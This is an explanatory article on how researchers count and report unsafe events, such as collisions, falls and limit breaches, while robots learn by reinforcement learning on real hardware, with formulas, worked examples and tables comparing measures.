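# Measuring and Reporting Safety During Training in Real-Robot Reinforcement Learning

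## Safety while a robot learns and safety after it has learned

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a controller improves by trial and error. The controller acts, receives a numerical score for the outcome, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. Engineers who use RL on robots often run the trials in a simulator, but some train on the physical robot because simulators reproduce contact, friction and camera images imperfectly. A robot that learns this way may collide with its surroundings or drop what it carries many times before it has a usable controller, and the success rate of the finished controller does not include those events.

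### One arm learning to insert a connector

Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, trained a Franka Research 3 robot arm to pick up a USB connector and insert it into a slot while avoiding forbidden regions of the motherboard and excessive contact forces. Ten times a second, the arm's software reads the *state*, which here consists of two camera images and 19 numbers, including the gripper's position, velocity and the force on it. It then issues an *action*, such as the next pose for the gripper to reach. The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, now usually a neural network. The *reward* is the score after each action. The simplest reward for an insertion task is 1 when the connector is in the slot and 0 otherwise.

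An *episode* is one attempt at the task. In the USB task, it lasts at most 120 steps, or 12 seconds. *Event2Reward* (2026) gives a real arm up to 400 steps to insert a memory module into a slot with a tolerance of about 2 mm, and a human operator judges whether the module is in. A *reset* between episodes returns the robot and the objects to a starting position. In the hardware experiments in *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026), a person does this by hand after every episode.

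The learning algorithm stores what happened in each episode and adjusts the policy to raise the expected *return*, the sum of rewards over time. A *training run* is the period, from the robot's first action to its last, in which the algorithm updates the policy from the robot's experience. The *final policy* is the policy at the end of the run, and researchers usually test it in separate evaluation trials.

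A robot's policy improves through trial and error, which leads to failures. Early in training, the algorithm has no reliable estimate of which actions lead to reward, so the robot has to try actions with uncertain outcomes, a process called *exploration*. A push that seats the connector may differ by a millimetre from one that jams it against the rim, and the algorithm learns the difference from attempts of both kinds. Shithil and Liu list the possible results: excessive contact forces, damaged objects, movements outside the workspace, and failures that need a person's help. An *unsafe event* is any such result that a study counts against safety. Some systems try to prevent these events with a recovery policy, a separate controller that takes over near danger, but the task policy still needs experience to learn from. As and colleagues write that learning from scratch on a real robot is likely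 to be "highly unsafe and time-consuming".

### The constrained Markov decision process

Researchers usually describe an RL task mathematically as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and a reward. This description has no separate term for safety. A designer can subtract reward for collisions, but the robot may still learn to collide when the reward for finishing the task outweighs the penalty.

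The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) credits to Altman's work of 1999, keeps the two quantities apart. Each step carries a *cost* $c$ as well as a reward $r$. The cost might be 1 when the contact force exceeds its limit and 0 otherwise. The designer also sets a budget $d$, and the problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d .$$

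Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost stays within the budget.

Both expectations are averages over a policy's episodes, so a policy can satisfy the constraint while some of its episodes exceed the budget. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in the simulation-only benchmark *CRAX*, call a policy safe when its average cost per episode stays below 25. Such a policy may still incur some cost in every episode.

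For a robot that learns on its own hardware there is a larger gap. The formula constrains a policy. It does not by itself tell anyone how many violations occur while the algorithm is finding that policy. Suppose each violation costs 1, and write $C(\pi)$ for the expected number of violations in one episode under policy $\pi$, without discounting. A training run of $N$ episodes uses a sequence of policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N$, and the expected number of violations over the run is

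$$C(\pi_1)+C(\pi_2)+\dots+C(\pi_N).$$

Proving that the final policy satisfies $C(\pi)\le d$ does not bound this sum. The same survey defines the goal of safe RL as maximising performance while satisfying the constraints during both training and deployment. Algorithms that solve the CMDP often fall short of this goal. According to *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), constrained policy optimisation methods generally do not guarantee that the constraint holds throughout learning.

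### Three claims that share the word "safe"

A paper that describes a method as safe may be making any of these claims:

- The final policy is safe.
- Every policy used during training was safe.
- Few unsafe events occurred during training.

A robot's safety during training can differ greatly from its safety afterwards. Suppose methods A and B each train the USB arm for 500 episodes, and the arm collides 4 times under method A and 40 times under method B. In evaluation trials after training, both final policies insert the connector 95% of the time and neither hits anything, so a table of final results would show no difference between the methods.

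If the budget is $d = 0.05$ collisions per episode and all 4 of method A's collisions fell in its first 50 episodes, its rate over those episodes was 0.08, which is above the budget. Method A therefore probably used some policies that broke the constraint, even though it caused few collisions. A third invented method, C, could keep every policy within the budget and still cause many collisions. If each of its policies causes 0.04 collisions per episode, the arm collides about 20 times in 500 episodes and about 200 times in 5,000. Even when every policy is guaranteed to stay within the budget, the limit on total collisions grows in proportion to the length of training.

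The 95% figure measures task success, so it does not establish that even the final policy is safe. The robot may scrape the board during a successful insertion or fail harmlessly by running out of time.

Simulated experiments show the same separation. In one *CRAX* task, a humanoid body earns reward for running and incurs cost whenever it exceeds a speed limit. Tomilin and colleagues compared the training curves of four constrained methods, each run with ten random seeds. All four methods were within the cost budget at the end of training, but three had exceeded it earlier. For one method, the excess averaged over training was larger than the budget itself.

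*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) makes the much stronger claim that training itself was safe. Its method passes each proposed action through a filter that overrides unsafe ones, and it recorded no violations in simulation on two tasks with five seeds each. The comparison method, the standard algorithm soft actor-critic (SAC), ran without the filter and accumulated violations until the running total levelled off. That plateau is evidence that the late policies caused few violations, and its height is the number of violations that occurred before training reached them. The filtered method's result depends on the filter being valid, which is much easier to ensure in a simulator, where the designer controls the physics.

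There is less evidence from hardware, but it supports the same conclusion. Two of the comparison methods that Shithil and Liu ran on the real USB task ended with success rates of 0.71 and 0.70, after averaging 56 and 37 unsafe events per training run, respectively.

A claim about safety during training may apply only to simulated robots, even when a paper reports hardware results. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* builds on an algorithm that keeps the constraint satisfied throughout learning with high probability, and the resulting policies run on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. These policies were trained in simulation and transferred "zero-shot" to the physical robots. The guarantee about learning therefore applies to the simulated runs, and the hardware results are evidence about the final policies.

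### Why the difference matters on hardware

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a robot that learns quickly by repeatedly crashing during training is not acceptable. The most obvious reason is that crashes can damage the robot. Exploration wears out a machine even without crashes, and Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) designed the small four-legged research robot in *The Open Ant* with this in mind. They 3D-printed its body and legs so that users can replace broken parts locally, and they warn that the motors in its cheaper version are more prone to wear and overheating.

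Failures also take time. If each collision in the invented example takes five minutes to clear, while someone frees the connector, inspects the arm and restarts the program, Method A loses 20 minutes and Method B loses 200, which is longer than the three-hour sessions in which Shithil and Liu trained their real arm. Lupu and colleagues avoided manual resets by changing the task. The rewarded direction flips when their robot crosses a boundary, so the robot walks back and forth and nobody has to carry it back to a starting line.

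The survey *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that safe exploration on real robots still requires human oversight and physical safeguards. This oversight brings people close to the robot, and *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) notes that the actions a learning agent selects can endanger the robot's surroundings as well as the robot. Forty collisions with a motherboard cost money, but if a technician keeps reaching into the space where they happen, they could also injure the technician. A success rate of 95% does not show this difference.

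How much safety during training matters depends on how long the robot has to practise. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) estimates that a two-legged robot would need tens of millions of interactions, or months of continuous operation, to learn a stable gait. The 1.2 kg robot of Lupu and colleagues learned to walk from scratch in about an hour. The estimate for bipeds therefore doesn't apply to robots in general, but even a robot that learns in an hour can fail often in that time.

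Almost none of these problems arise in a simulator. After a crash, the program restores the starting state and continues. In *CRAX*, Tomilin and colleagues trained a simulated two-joint arm for a full run of 500 million steps in 13 minutes on a single graphics processor. A physical arm running at the same control rate, 50 actions a second, would need about 116 days for the same number of steps, not counting resets. Researchers using fast simulators have little practical reason to care whether the first tenth of a run contained a hundred collisions or ten thousand. Simulation also leaves out some of the physics that makes collisions damaging. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes simulation as cheap and repeatable but says it misses some physical effects, whereas hardware captures real contact and wear but allows few trials.

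A robot can make its early mistakes in simulation and then continue training on hardware from a competent policy. As and colleagues recommend this after more than 100 training runs on three real robots, but they also found that careless fine-tuning can destroy the robot's initial competence. The algorithm starts with estimates from the simulator of how good each action is. Under real physics, some of these estimates are too high, so the policy shifts towards those actions and takes the robot into less familiar states, where the estimates are even less accurate. As and colleagues studied this process in detail on a simulated race car, and they measured lost reward rather than collisions. Their finding is still a reason to doubt that training is safe throughout just because the starting and final policies are safe.

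### Where the demand for training-time counts came from

In *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, which describes nine obstacles to using RL outside the laboratory, Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) made an early and explicit request to count violations during training. They argue that real systems do not have separate training and evaluation environments, so exploratory actions have consequences and the agent has to act safely throughout learning. They also distinguish methods that prevent violations during training from methods that violate constraints during training but produce a trained policy that satisfies them.

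Their proposed measure was a list of counts, one for each constraint. If a task has $K$ constraints, and $c_j(s_i,a_i)$ is 1 when step $i$ breaks constraint $j$, the measure is

$$J^{\text{safety}}(\pi)=\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{T}c_j(s_i,a_i)\Big)_{1\le j\le K}.$$

Earlier work had added all violations into one number. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues thought that number was a good global summary but wanted the separate counts reported too. For example, a USB arm with 30 excessive forces, eight entries into forbidden regions and two dropped connectors has the same total of 40 violations as one with two excessive forces, eight entries and 30 drops, but the first arm is much more likely to have broken something. They also considered it essential to view how the counts evolve "during both training and once running on the environment". As written, each count is a sum over $T$ steps under one policy. The paper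 does not spell out that getting totals for a training run requires adding up the counts for all the policies along the way.

A year later, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) published a larger study, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, which turned the obstacles into a set of simulated tasks. They trained two algorithms for 30,000 episodes, with five seeds each, on a cart balancing a pole, a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. Each task had its own constraints, which for the cart were limits on its position, its acceleration, and the speed of the pole near the balance point.

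The 2020 study by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describes tracking violations of each constraint "throughout training", but its plots cover less than that. One set shows the average number of violations after the algorithm has converged, for stricter and looser versions of the limits, and another shows when violations occur within an episode. The plot for a later experiment, which mixed the task reward with a reward for satisfying constraints, also shows violations at convergence. None of these plots shows a running total over the 30,000 episodes. The plots were narrower because the algorithms in the first experiment ignored the constraints, and the purpose was to show how hard the limits were to meet. However, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues did calculate the reward lost before convergence by summing the shortfall in return over every episode, and they could have summed violations in the same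 way.

The gap remained in 2024, when *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* criticized the metrics in safe-RL benchmarks for either ignoring safety during training or giving only a general impression of it. The paper reports the trained policy's return alongside the cost rate, which is total cost over training divided by the total number of environment steps. These results also come from simulation.

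## What is counted as an unsafe event

Published definitions of an unsafe event range from a torso that leans a few degrees too far to a robot that needs repair, so the same training run can produce very different totals depending on the definition.

### Four kinds of event

A *limit breach*, which safe-RL papers usually call a constraint violation, is a time step or episode in which a measured quantity crosses a threshold the researchers set beforehand. The quantity may be torso tilt, wrist force or joint speed. A *physical failure* is an unwanted outcome in the world, such as a fall, a collision or a dropped object. *Damage or injury* is harm that remains afterwards, such as a cracked camera or a bruised hand. In a *near miss*, the robot comes close to a failure but avoids it because it recovers or something catches it.

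A single incident can count as several kinds of unsafe event, as when a walking robot leans past its limit, falls and breaks a sensor. But not every fall causes damage. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that takes over a humanoid robot when a fall has become unavoidable and tries to land it gently. They tested it on more than 5,000 simulated falls. The rate of contacts with protected parts, such as the head and hands, was 99% under the ordinary walking controller and 0.7% under the protective policy, a difference that a count of falls would not show.

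Exceeding a limit does not necessarily cause damage either. Even with the protective policy, the torque on a joint peaked at an average of 2.47 times its rated maximum. Meng and colleagues consider this acceptable because such motors can typically withstand brief peaks of three to five times their rating.

Safety counts can easily leave out near misses. To train their fall predictor, Meng and colleagues labelled the first two thirds of each simulated trajectory "safe" and the last moments before impact "falling", and excluded the ambiguous stretch in between. The safe part deliberately includes wobbles from which the robot recovered. This labelling reduces false alarms, but a safety count based on it would not distinguish a robot that nearly fell from one that walked steadily.

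### How detectors work and how they err

Some robots measure contact forces with a sensor at the wrist, and others estimate them from their joints. In the second case, software uses a model of the robot to predict how it should move under its motor torques, and any discrepancy between the predicted and actual motion suggests that something is pushing on it. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025), which studies legged robots, registers a collision when this discrepancy exceeds a threshold. *Proprioceptive Robot Collision Detection through Gaussian Process Regression* (2019) explains that the threshold is necessary because model errors and sensor noise produce a discrepancy even when nothing touches the robot. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes more light contacts to be missed.

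van Dam, Tulbure and colleagues (2022), in *Collision detection and identification for a legged manipulator*, measured these errors on a real four-legged robot with an arm. They produced 416 collisions with a hand-held force sensor, which also supplied the true force. Their detector found 99% of the collisions, and 98% of its alarms were correct. All the misses occurred while the robot was trotting, when its footfalls added up to 35 newtons (N) of noise to the force estimate. Only 12 of the 416 collisions took place during trotting. If the 99% is rounded to the nearest whole number, the detector missed between three and six of those 12. The overall figure therefore says little about how well the detector would work on a robot that is learning to walk.

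A detector can also count one collision twice. The filter that van Dam and colleagues used responds to sudden changes in force, so a sustained push produces one peak when it starts and another when it ends. A conventional detector would count two collisions, but theirs treats the second peak as the end of the first collision.

Detection also takes time. *Towards Human-Robot Collaboration with Parallel Robots* (2023) reports tests on a real robot in which the software registered contacts 9 to 58 milliseconds late. In one collision, the force estimates passed their 12 N threshold within 10 milliseconds, but the measured force still reached 80 N. Joint sensors also may not show where the contact occurred. A contact in a plane has three unknowns (two components of force and a position), but a leg with two joints provides only two torque readings, so the readings alone may not distinguish an intended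 footstep from a blow to the shin.

Researchers often detect falls with an inertial sensor, which measures the torso's orientation and rotation. Even small error rates matter because the software checks so often. Meng and colleagues' fall predictor wrongly flagged 0.06% of stable states in simulation. It makes 50 predictions a second, so at that rate an hour of stable walking would produce about 108 false flags. In controlled push tests on the real robot, however, it raised no false alarms.

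Motion capture tracks the robot with external cameras. Meng and colleagues used it to measure the impact of real falls and found a peak impulse of 286 newton-seconds under the protective policy and 367 when the joints only resisted motion. Cameras can lose sight of a robot's markers, particularly when it is lying on them, and they measure motion relative to the room. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robot Trains Robot* that a humanoid walking on a treadmill has a speed close to zero by this measure. A speed limit checked by motion capture alone would therefore miss a robot walking too fast on a treadmill.

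A person can recognise failures for which no sensor exists, such as a connector that has jammed at an angle. In the USB experiments described earlier, Shithil and Liu had the first failing time step of each real trajectory marked by hand. They do not report how often two annotators would choose the same step. People can also miss brief contacts, and a worn gear may not show up in a video or force log, so finding it may take an inspection.

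### A tilt limit on a walking robot

Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, trained a 7 kg four-legged robot called Minitaur to walk on flat ground, a soft mattress and a doormat with crevices. The training took place on the physical robot. Falls could damage its motors, and each reset took more than 12 seconds, which was longer than an episode. To reduce the number of falls, the algorithm constrained the tilt of the robot's torso using the function

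$$f_s=\min\big(\hat p-|p|,\ \hat r-|r|\big).$$

Here $p$ is the pitch (forward and backward tilt) and $r$ is the roll (sideways tilt). Their limits are $\hat p=\pi/12$, or 15°, and $\hat r=\pi/6$, or 30°. Each difference is the margin left before the torso reaches a limit, and $f_s$ is the smaller of the two. With a pitch of 10° and a roll of 5°, the margins are 5° and 25°, so $f_s$ is 5°. If the roll increases to 32°, its margin and $f_s$ both fall to −2°, meaning the robot has exceeded the roll limit.

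A robot that pitches to 16° and then regains its balance has breached the limit without falling. A robot can also fall without breaching the limit, if its legs fold evenly and it drops onto its belly with its torso level. The constraint allows some breaches because it only requires the expected value of $f_s$ to be at least zero, just as the cost budget of a CMDP limits an average.

The training surface can also affect the number of unsafe events counted. Ha and colleagues observed that the policies trained on the mattress tilted the torso more, which lifted the feet higher above the soft surface. They used the same limits in all their experiments, so a robot could breach the tilt limit more often on the mattress because it had found a suitable gait, even if it fell no more often.

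The hardware results use a different measure, the number of times a person had to reset the robot. On flat ground, two of the three training runs needed no manual resets and the third needed two, both because the robot was stuck in a corner. Training on the mattress and the doormat took 20 to 30 manual resets, and Ha and colleagues attribute the increase largely to the smaller training areas. These figures do not show how often the robot fell, because it had a hand-designed controller for standing up and could continue after a fall without help.

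Ha and colleagues counted falls in simulation, where they ran each method with five random seeds. With their method, the robot fell about 40 times while learning to walk, compared with over 100 times with the same algorithm without a safety constraint. They counted departures from the training area separately. In simulation, training the robot to walk in several directions reduced these departures to 5–10% of the number under single-direction training.

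### A force limit on an assembly arm

A robot arm that assembles parts has to touch them, so contact alone cannot count as a failure. *Learning Force Control for Contact-rich Manipulation Tasks with Rigid Position-controlled Robots* (Beltran-Hernandez, Petit and colleagues, 2020) defined a collision as a contact force above a maximum, $F_{\max}$, in any direction. On the real UR3 arm, a sensor at the end of the arm measured the force, a low-pass filter smoothed the signal, and the episode ended when the force exceeded $F_{\max}$. The paper does not give a number for $F_{\max}$, so another laboratory cannot apply the same definition.

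The safety software also checked every command before the arm moved. If no joint position could produce the requested pose, or if reaching it would require a joint to move too fast, the arm stayed still for that step. These refused commands also breached a limit, but they do not appear in the collision counts. A blow to the elbow might not appear either, since the sensor is at the far end of the arm.

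Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues tested in simulation whether penalising safety violations in the reward would reduce collisions. The arm had to insert a square peg into a hole with a clearance of 1 mm. They compared eight versions of the controller, training each version three times with each reward, for 50,000 steps per run. In the table below, P and A stand for parallel and admittance force control, and the number is how many values the policy sets at each step. The last column gives the reduction as a share of the count without the penalty.

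| Controller (simulation) | Collisions per run without penalty | Collisions per run with penalty | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A-8 | 455 | 326 | 28% |
| A-13 | 408 | 350 | 14% |
| A-13pd | 462 | 300 | 35% |
| A-18 | 457 | 451 | 1% |
| P-9 | 369 | 187 | 49% |
| P-14 | 206 | 121 | 41% |
| P-19 | 392 | 183 | 53% |
| P-24 | 337 | 219 | 35% |

The paper reports larger changes, up to 115% for P-19, because it divides by the count with the penalty, which is smaller. A count cannot fall by more than 100%, so the 115% is not a percentage reduction. The penalty still helped most versions considerably, but it made almost no difference to A-18.

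On hardware, Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues trained only with the penalty, so there is no matching comparison. They ran two of the controllers twice on each of two tasks, for 20,000 steps per run. When fitting a metal ring onto a bolt, P-14 averaged 45 collisions per run and A-13pd averaged 34. When inserting a metal peg into a pulley, P-14 averaged 26 and A-13pd averaged 4. In the simulated task, however, A-13pd had more than twice as many collisions as P-14. Two hardware runs per controller on each task are weak evidence that A-13pd is safer, but the reversal is a good reason not to assume that a ranking from simulation will hold on a real arm.

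The pulley task required more precision than the ring task, with a clearance of 0.05 mm rather than 0.2 mm, but it had fewer collisions. Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues attribute this to the pulley's slightly flexible centre, which made contact less stiff. The same positioning error produces less force against a flexible part than against a rigid one, so whether an error exceeds a force threshold depends partly on the material the robot touches.

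### One incident with three possible scores

Suppose a walking robot on a safety tether tilts past its limit for 30 consecutive time steps. During the last of these steps its body touches the ground, and the tether then catches it and pulls it upright. Nothing breaks, and nobody has to touch the robot. The number of unsafe events depends on the counting rule:

| What the study counts | Score |
|---|---:|
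| Time steps past the tilt limit | 30 |
| Unbroken periods past the tilt limit | 1 |
| Contacts between the body and the ground | 1 |
| Falls that need a manual reset | 0 |
| Cases of damage | 0 |

All five scores are correct under their own rules. The score of 30 also depends on how often the software checks the tilt. The breach lasts 0.6 seconds, which software running at 50 steps a second records as 30 violations and software running at 10 steps a second would record as six. If the torso came back within the limit for a single step in the middle, the second rule would count two events instead of one.

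One study may use two of these rules for different purposes. Shithil and Liu label every step after the first failure as unsafe when they train their safety predictor, but they count a continuous failure as one unsafe event and add another only if the robot is reset and fails again.

The counting rule can change which method looks safer. Suppose the incident above is the only one in method A's training run, while under method B the robot leans past the limit ten times, for two steps each, and never touches the ground. Method B looks safer by violating steps (20 to 30) and ground contacts (0 to 1), but method A looks safer by separate breaches (1 to 10). Neither method has any manual resets or damage.

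The tether makes classification harder because it changes what happens after the robot loses its balance. In the hardware experiments of Hu and colleagues, a robot arm held a 3.4 kg humanoid by four elastic ropes. The system registered a failure when the humanoid's torso pitched past a threshold or when the ropes pulled hard horizontally on the arm's force sensor. The arm then lifted the humanoid to reset it. Under this rule, the incident would probably count as one failure and end long before the 30th step.

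During their walking experiments, Hu and colleagues gradually lowered the arm until the ropes gave almost no support. A loss of balance that the ropes would have absorbed early in training could become a fall later. If a study with this set-up counted only ground contacts, the count could rise even as the policy improved. Researchers therefore have to decide before training starts whether a catch by the ropes counts as a near miss or a fall.

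### Adding unlike events and moving thresholds

Many studies combine several kinds of event into one measure. *Don't Run with Scissors* (2025), which tests compressed versions of robot-control networks, calls a manipulation episode unsafe if it violates any of five safety measures. An episode can be unsafe because a joint comes within 0.1% of its limit or because an object moves faster than 1 metre per second, so the same label can apply whether the robot threw something or only stretched an arm. Shithil and Liu's count of unsafe events similarly combines entries into forbidden regions with excessive forces.

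A learning algorithm needs a single number to optimise. In simulation, the robot's policy in *SLAC* (2025) learns from a safety reward that adds together penalties for large actions, abrupt changes of action, collisions and excessive force. Combining these penalties is reasonable for training, but the total does not replace the separate counts that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues asked for.

Adding events together without weights treats them as equally bad. When Meng and colleagues trained their protective policy, they weighted forces on the head and hands at 1,000 and forces on the torso and thighs at 0.5, based on replacement cost and how much the robot depends on each part. A given force on the head therefore counts 2,000 times as much as the same force on the torso. Other researchers could defend different weights.

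The total also tends to depend mostly on whichever event has the most opportunities to occur. In one set of simulated household tasks in *SafeManip* (2026), the robots encountered between 8.3 and 18.8 situations per episode that tested the rules on collision and contact, but only 1.5 to 2.2 that tested whether they released objects stably. A method that became much worse at releasing objects stably could still lower its total by colliding slightly less often.

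Even when only one kind of event is counted, the choice of threshold can change which method appears safer. Suppose two methods each train a walking robot for 100 episodes. With the first, the torso's pitch peaks at 17° in 40 episodes. With the second, it peaks at 25° in 10 episodes. In all other episodes, it stays below 12°. Under the 15° limit used by Ha and colleagues, the first method has 40 unsafe episodes and the second has 10, so the second appears safer. Under a 20° limit applied to the same episodes, the first has none and the second still has 10, so the first appears safer.

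Meng and colleagues measured a similar effect in simulation by changing the labels used to train their fall predictor. When they moved the start of the "falling" period from 0.1 to 0.4 seconds before impact, the share of stable states that the predictor wrongly flagged rose from 0.04% to 0.16%, and the average warning time before impact rose from 0.29 to 0.70 seconds. The better setting depends on whether a false alarm or a late warning does more harm, so researchers can reasonably choose different thresholds for different robots, but their counts are then not directly comparable.

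### The case for conservative limits

Despite these problems, counting only damage and ignoring limit breaches would be a poor measure in most hardware experiments, because a laboratory usually trains each method only a few times. If nothing breaks, every method scores zero and the count cannot rank them. If something does break, the robot may no longer be usable. Meng and colleagues warn that one uncontrolled fall can put a full-size humanoid out of operation.

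A conservative limit provides data earlier than damage does. A robot may exceed 15° of pitch many times before it falls badly enough to damage a motor, and the algorithm can learn from each breach. Damage is a much sparser signal. Meng and colleagues needed about 280 hours of GPU time to train their protective policy, which they attribute to impacts occupying only brief moments of each fall. A limit can also prevent the event it stands in for. The speed check used by Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues stopped a command before the arm moved, whereas their force check could act only after a collision.

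The argument depends on whether fewer breaches lead to fewer failures. The simulated results of Ha and colleagues suggest that they do for tilt, since the method that constrained tilt had less than half as many falls as the one that did not. In the same experiments, a very large fixed penalty for tilting made safety conflict with learning to walk. The best penalty would be hard to find on a real robot because the search requires many training runs.

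The evidence is weaker for damage. Neither Ha and colleagues nor Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues reported damage alongside their hardware counts, so we cannot tell from their results how many tilt breaches or excessive forces a robot can take before something breaks. Few breaches are a reasonable early sign of safety when the same training runs also have few falls and collisions. If breaches decrease but falls do not, the limit is probably set on the wrong quantity.

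## Totals, rates and ratios of violations

After deciding which events to count, researchers must summarise the counts for a whole training run. They can report the total, divide it by the amount of practice, or compare it with the number of successes. The choice can reverse the ranking of two methods.

### Seven summaries of one run

A training run has $N$ episodes. Episode $i$ lasts $T_i$ steps and contains $C_i$ violations. If the cost function assigns 1 to each violation, $C_i$ is also the cost of the episode. The run takes $H_{\text{wall}}$ hours from start to finish, and the robot moves for $H_{\text{move}}$ of those hours. The robot completes the task in $S$ of the $N$ episodes.

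| Measure | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative count | $C=\sum_{i=1}^{N}C_i$ | How many violations did the training cause? |
| Cost rate | $C\,/\sum_{i=1}^{N}T_i$ | How often did a step break a limit? |
| Violations per episode | $C/N$ | How many violations did an average attempt contain? |
| Violations per wall-clock hour | $C/H_{\text{wall}}$ | How often did the laboratory have to deal with one? |
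| Violations per moving hour | $C/H_{\text{move}}$ | How hazardous was the robot while it moved? |
| Largest episode cost | $\max_i C_i$ | How bad was the worst attempt? |
| Success-to-violation ratio | $(S+1)/(C+1)$ | How much success did the robot achieve for each violation? |

Wear and repair costs follow the cumulative count most closely, because 40 collisions with the table wear a gripper about as much over a week as over a day. However, a robot can have a low total because it practised less. Rates correct for this by dividing the count by exposure, the amount of activity in which a violation could occur. Wall-clock time is a poor measure of exposure, since a parked robot rarely collides with anything, but it matters to the person supervising the robot.

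The largest episode cost depends on how violations are distributed across the run. A hundred collisions could occur one per episode, or all in a single episode in which the gripper keeps striking the board. The other six measures could be identical in both cases. A related measure, maximum consecutive cost, is the length of the longest unbroken stretch of violating steps. A maximum also tends to rise with the number of episodes, because each episode is another chance to exceed the previous worst, so it is most useful for comparing runs of similar length.

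### Two three-hour runs

In a hypothetical comparison, two methods each train the same robot arm for three hours. In run A, the arm collides 30 times in 600 episodes and moves for 2.5 hours. In run B, it collides 18 times in 200 episodes and moves for one hour. The arm takes ten actions a second while moving, so run A has 90,000 steps and run B has 36,000.

| Measure | Run A | Run B | Safer run |
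|---|---:|---:|---|
| Collisions | 30 | 18 | B |
| Collisions per wall-clock hour | 10 | 6 | B |
| Collisions per episode | 0.05 | 0.09 | A |
| Collisions per moving hour | 12 | 18 | A |
| Collisions per 1,000 steps | 0.33 | 0.50 | A |

The measures rank the two runs differently because the arms are idle for different amounts of time. The arm in run A is idle for half an hour, or 3 seconds per episode. The arm in run B is idle for two hours, or 36 seconds per episode, perhaps because a person resets the parts by hand. Run B's arm collides more often while moving, and its total is lower only because it moves less.

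Method A may have the lower average rate only because its run was longer. Robots often collide less as they learn, so a rate averaged over a long run includes more of the safer, later period. If 25 of the 30 collisions in run A happened in the first hour of motion, the arm in run B, with 18, was safer at the same stage of training. Comparing the runs over equal amounts of motion would reveal this.

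A laboratory that only wants a working policy might prefer the totals. If the policy in run B inserts the part reliably after 200 episodes, and the one in run A needs all 600 to do so equally well, method B has reached the same result with 18 collisions instead of 30. The wall-clock rate is more useful for planning supervision. On average, a technician would have to handle a collision every six minutes in run A and every ten minutes in run B.

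An arm that holds a connector still against the rim of a slot may be pressing too hard even though it is not moving. Researchers who divide excessive-force events by moving time should therefore define moving time and state whether it includes such periods. With only 18 and 30 events, chance could also explain some of the difference, so the rates need confidence intervals.

### The cost rate in Safety Gym

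OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated tasks for measuring progress towards agents that respect safety constraints while they train. A robot moves through a cluttered area to reach a goal, press a button or push a box, and has to avoid hazards such as fragile vases and moving objects.

When Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced these tasks in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they found no agreed way to compare safety during training. Some earlier researchers had compared learning curves by eye and preferred methods with fewer or smaller spikes in cost. Others had counted how many times the agent entered an undesired state. Ray and colleagues endorsed counting and argued that it should cover all of the agent's experience, not just separate tests.

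"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" proposes measuring safety during training by the cost rate, which is the total cost divided by the number of training steps. In its experiments, the cost is 1 at any step with an unsafe interaction, whatever its source, and 0 otherwise. The paper calls the decision to use a rate instead of a total "nonobvious and potentially controversial". One reason it gives is that a rate allows informative comparisons between runs of unequal length. The main weakness it identifies is that a much longer run can average away a bad beginning. A run with 1,000 violations in its first 100,000 steps has a cost rate of 0.01. If it continues for another 900,000 steps without a violation, the rate falls to 0.001, although the total is still 1,000.

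The cost rate also has a simple relationship to a cost budget. If $\rho$ is the cost rate and $\bar T$ is the average episode length, then

$$\frac{C}{N}=\rho\,\bar T .$$

The average training episode stays within a budget $d$ when the cost rate $\rho$ times the mean episode length $\bar T$ is at most $d$. With episodes of 1,000 steps and a budget of 25, the cost rate can be at most 0.025 per step.

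Ray and colleagues reported the cost rate alongside the return and the cost per episode. They rank every agent that satisfies the constraint above every agent that does not, and use the cost rate only to compare agents that satisfy it and have trained for the same number of steps. A method with many violations early in training can therefore outrank one with very few if the second method's final policy slightly exceeds the cost limit. This ranking makes sense for choosing a simulator-trained policy to deploy, but it is questionable when a robot makes its early mistakes on its own hardware.

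Their results on 18 simulated tasks, with three random seeds per task, show why the extra column is useful. They scaled each measure so that proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm, scores 1. Neither PPO nor trust region policy optimization (TRPO) takes cost into account. The Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO add a penalty for cost and adjust its size during training. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) is designed to enforce the constraint at every update.

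| Algorithm (simulation) | Return | Cost above budget at end of training | Cost rate over training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

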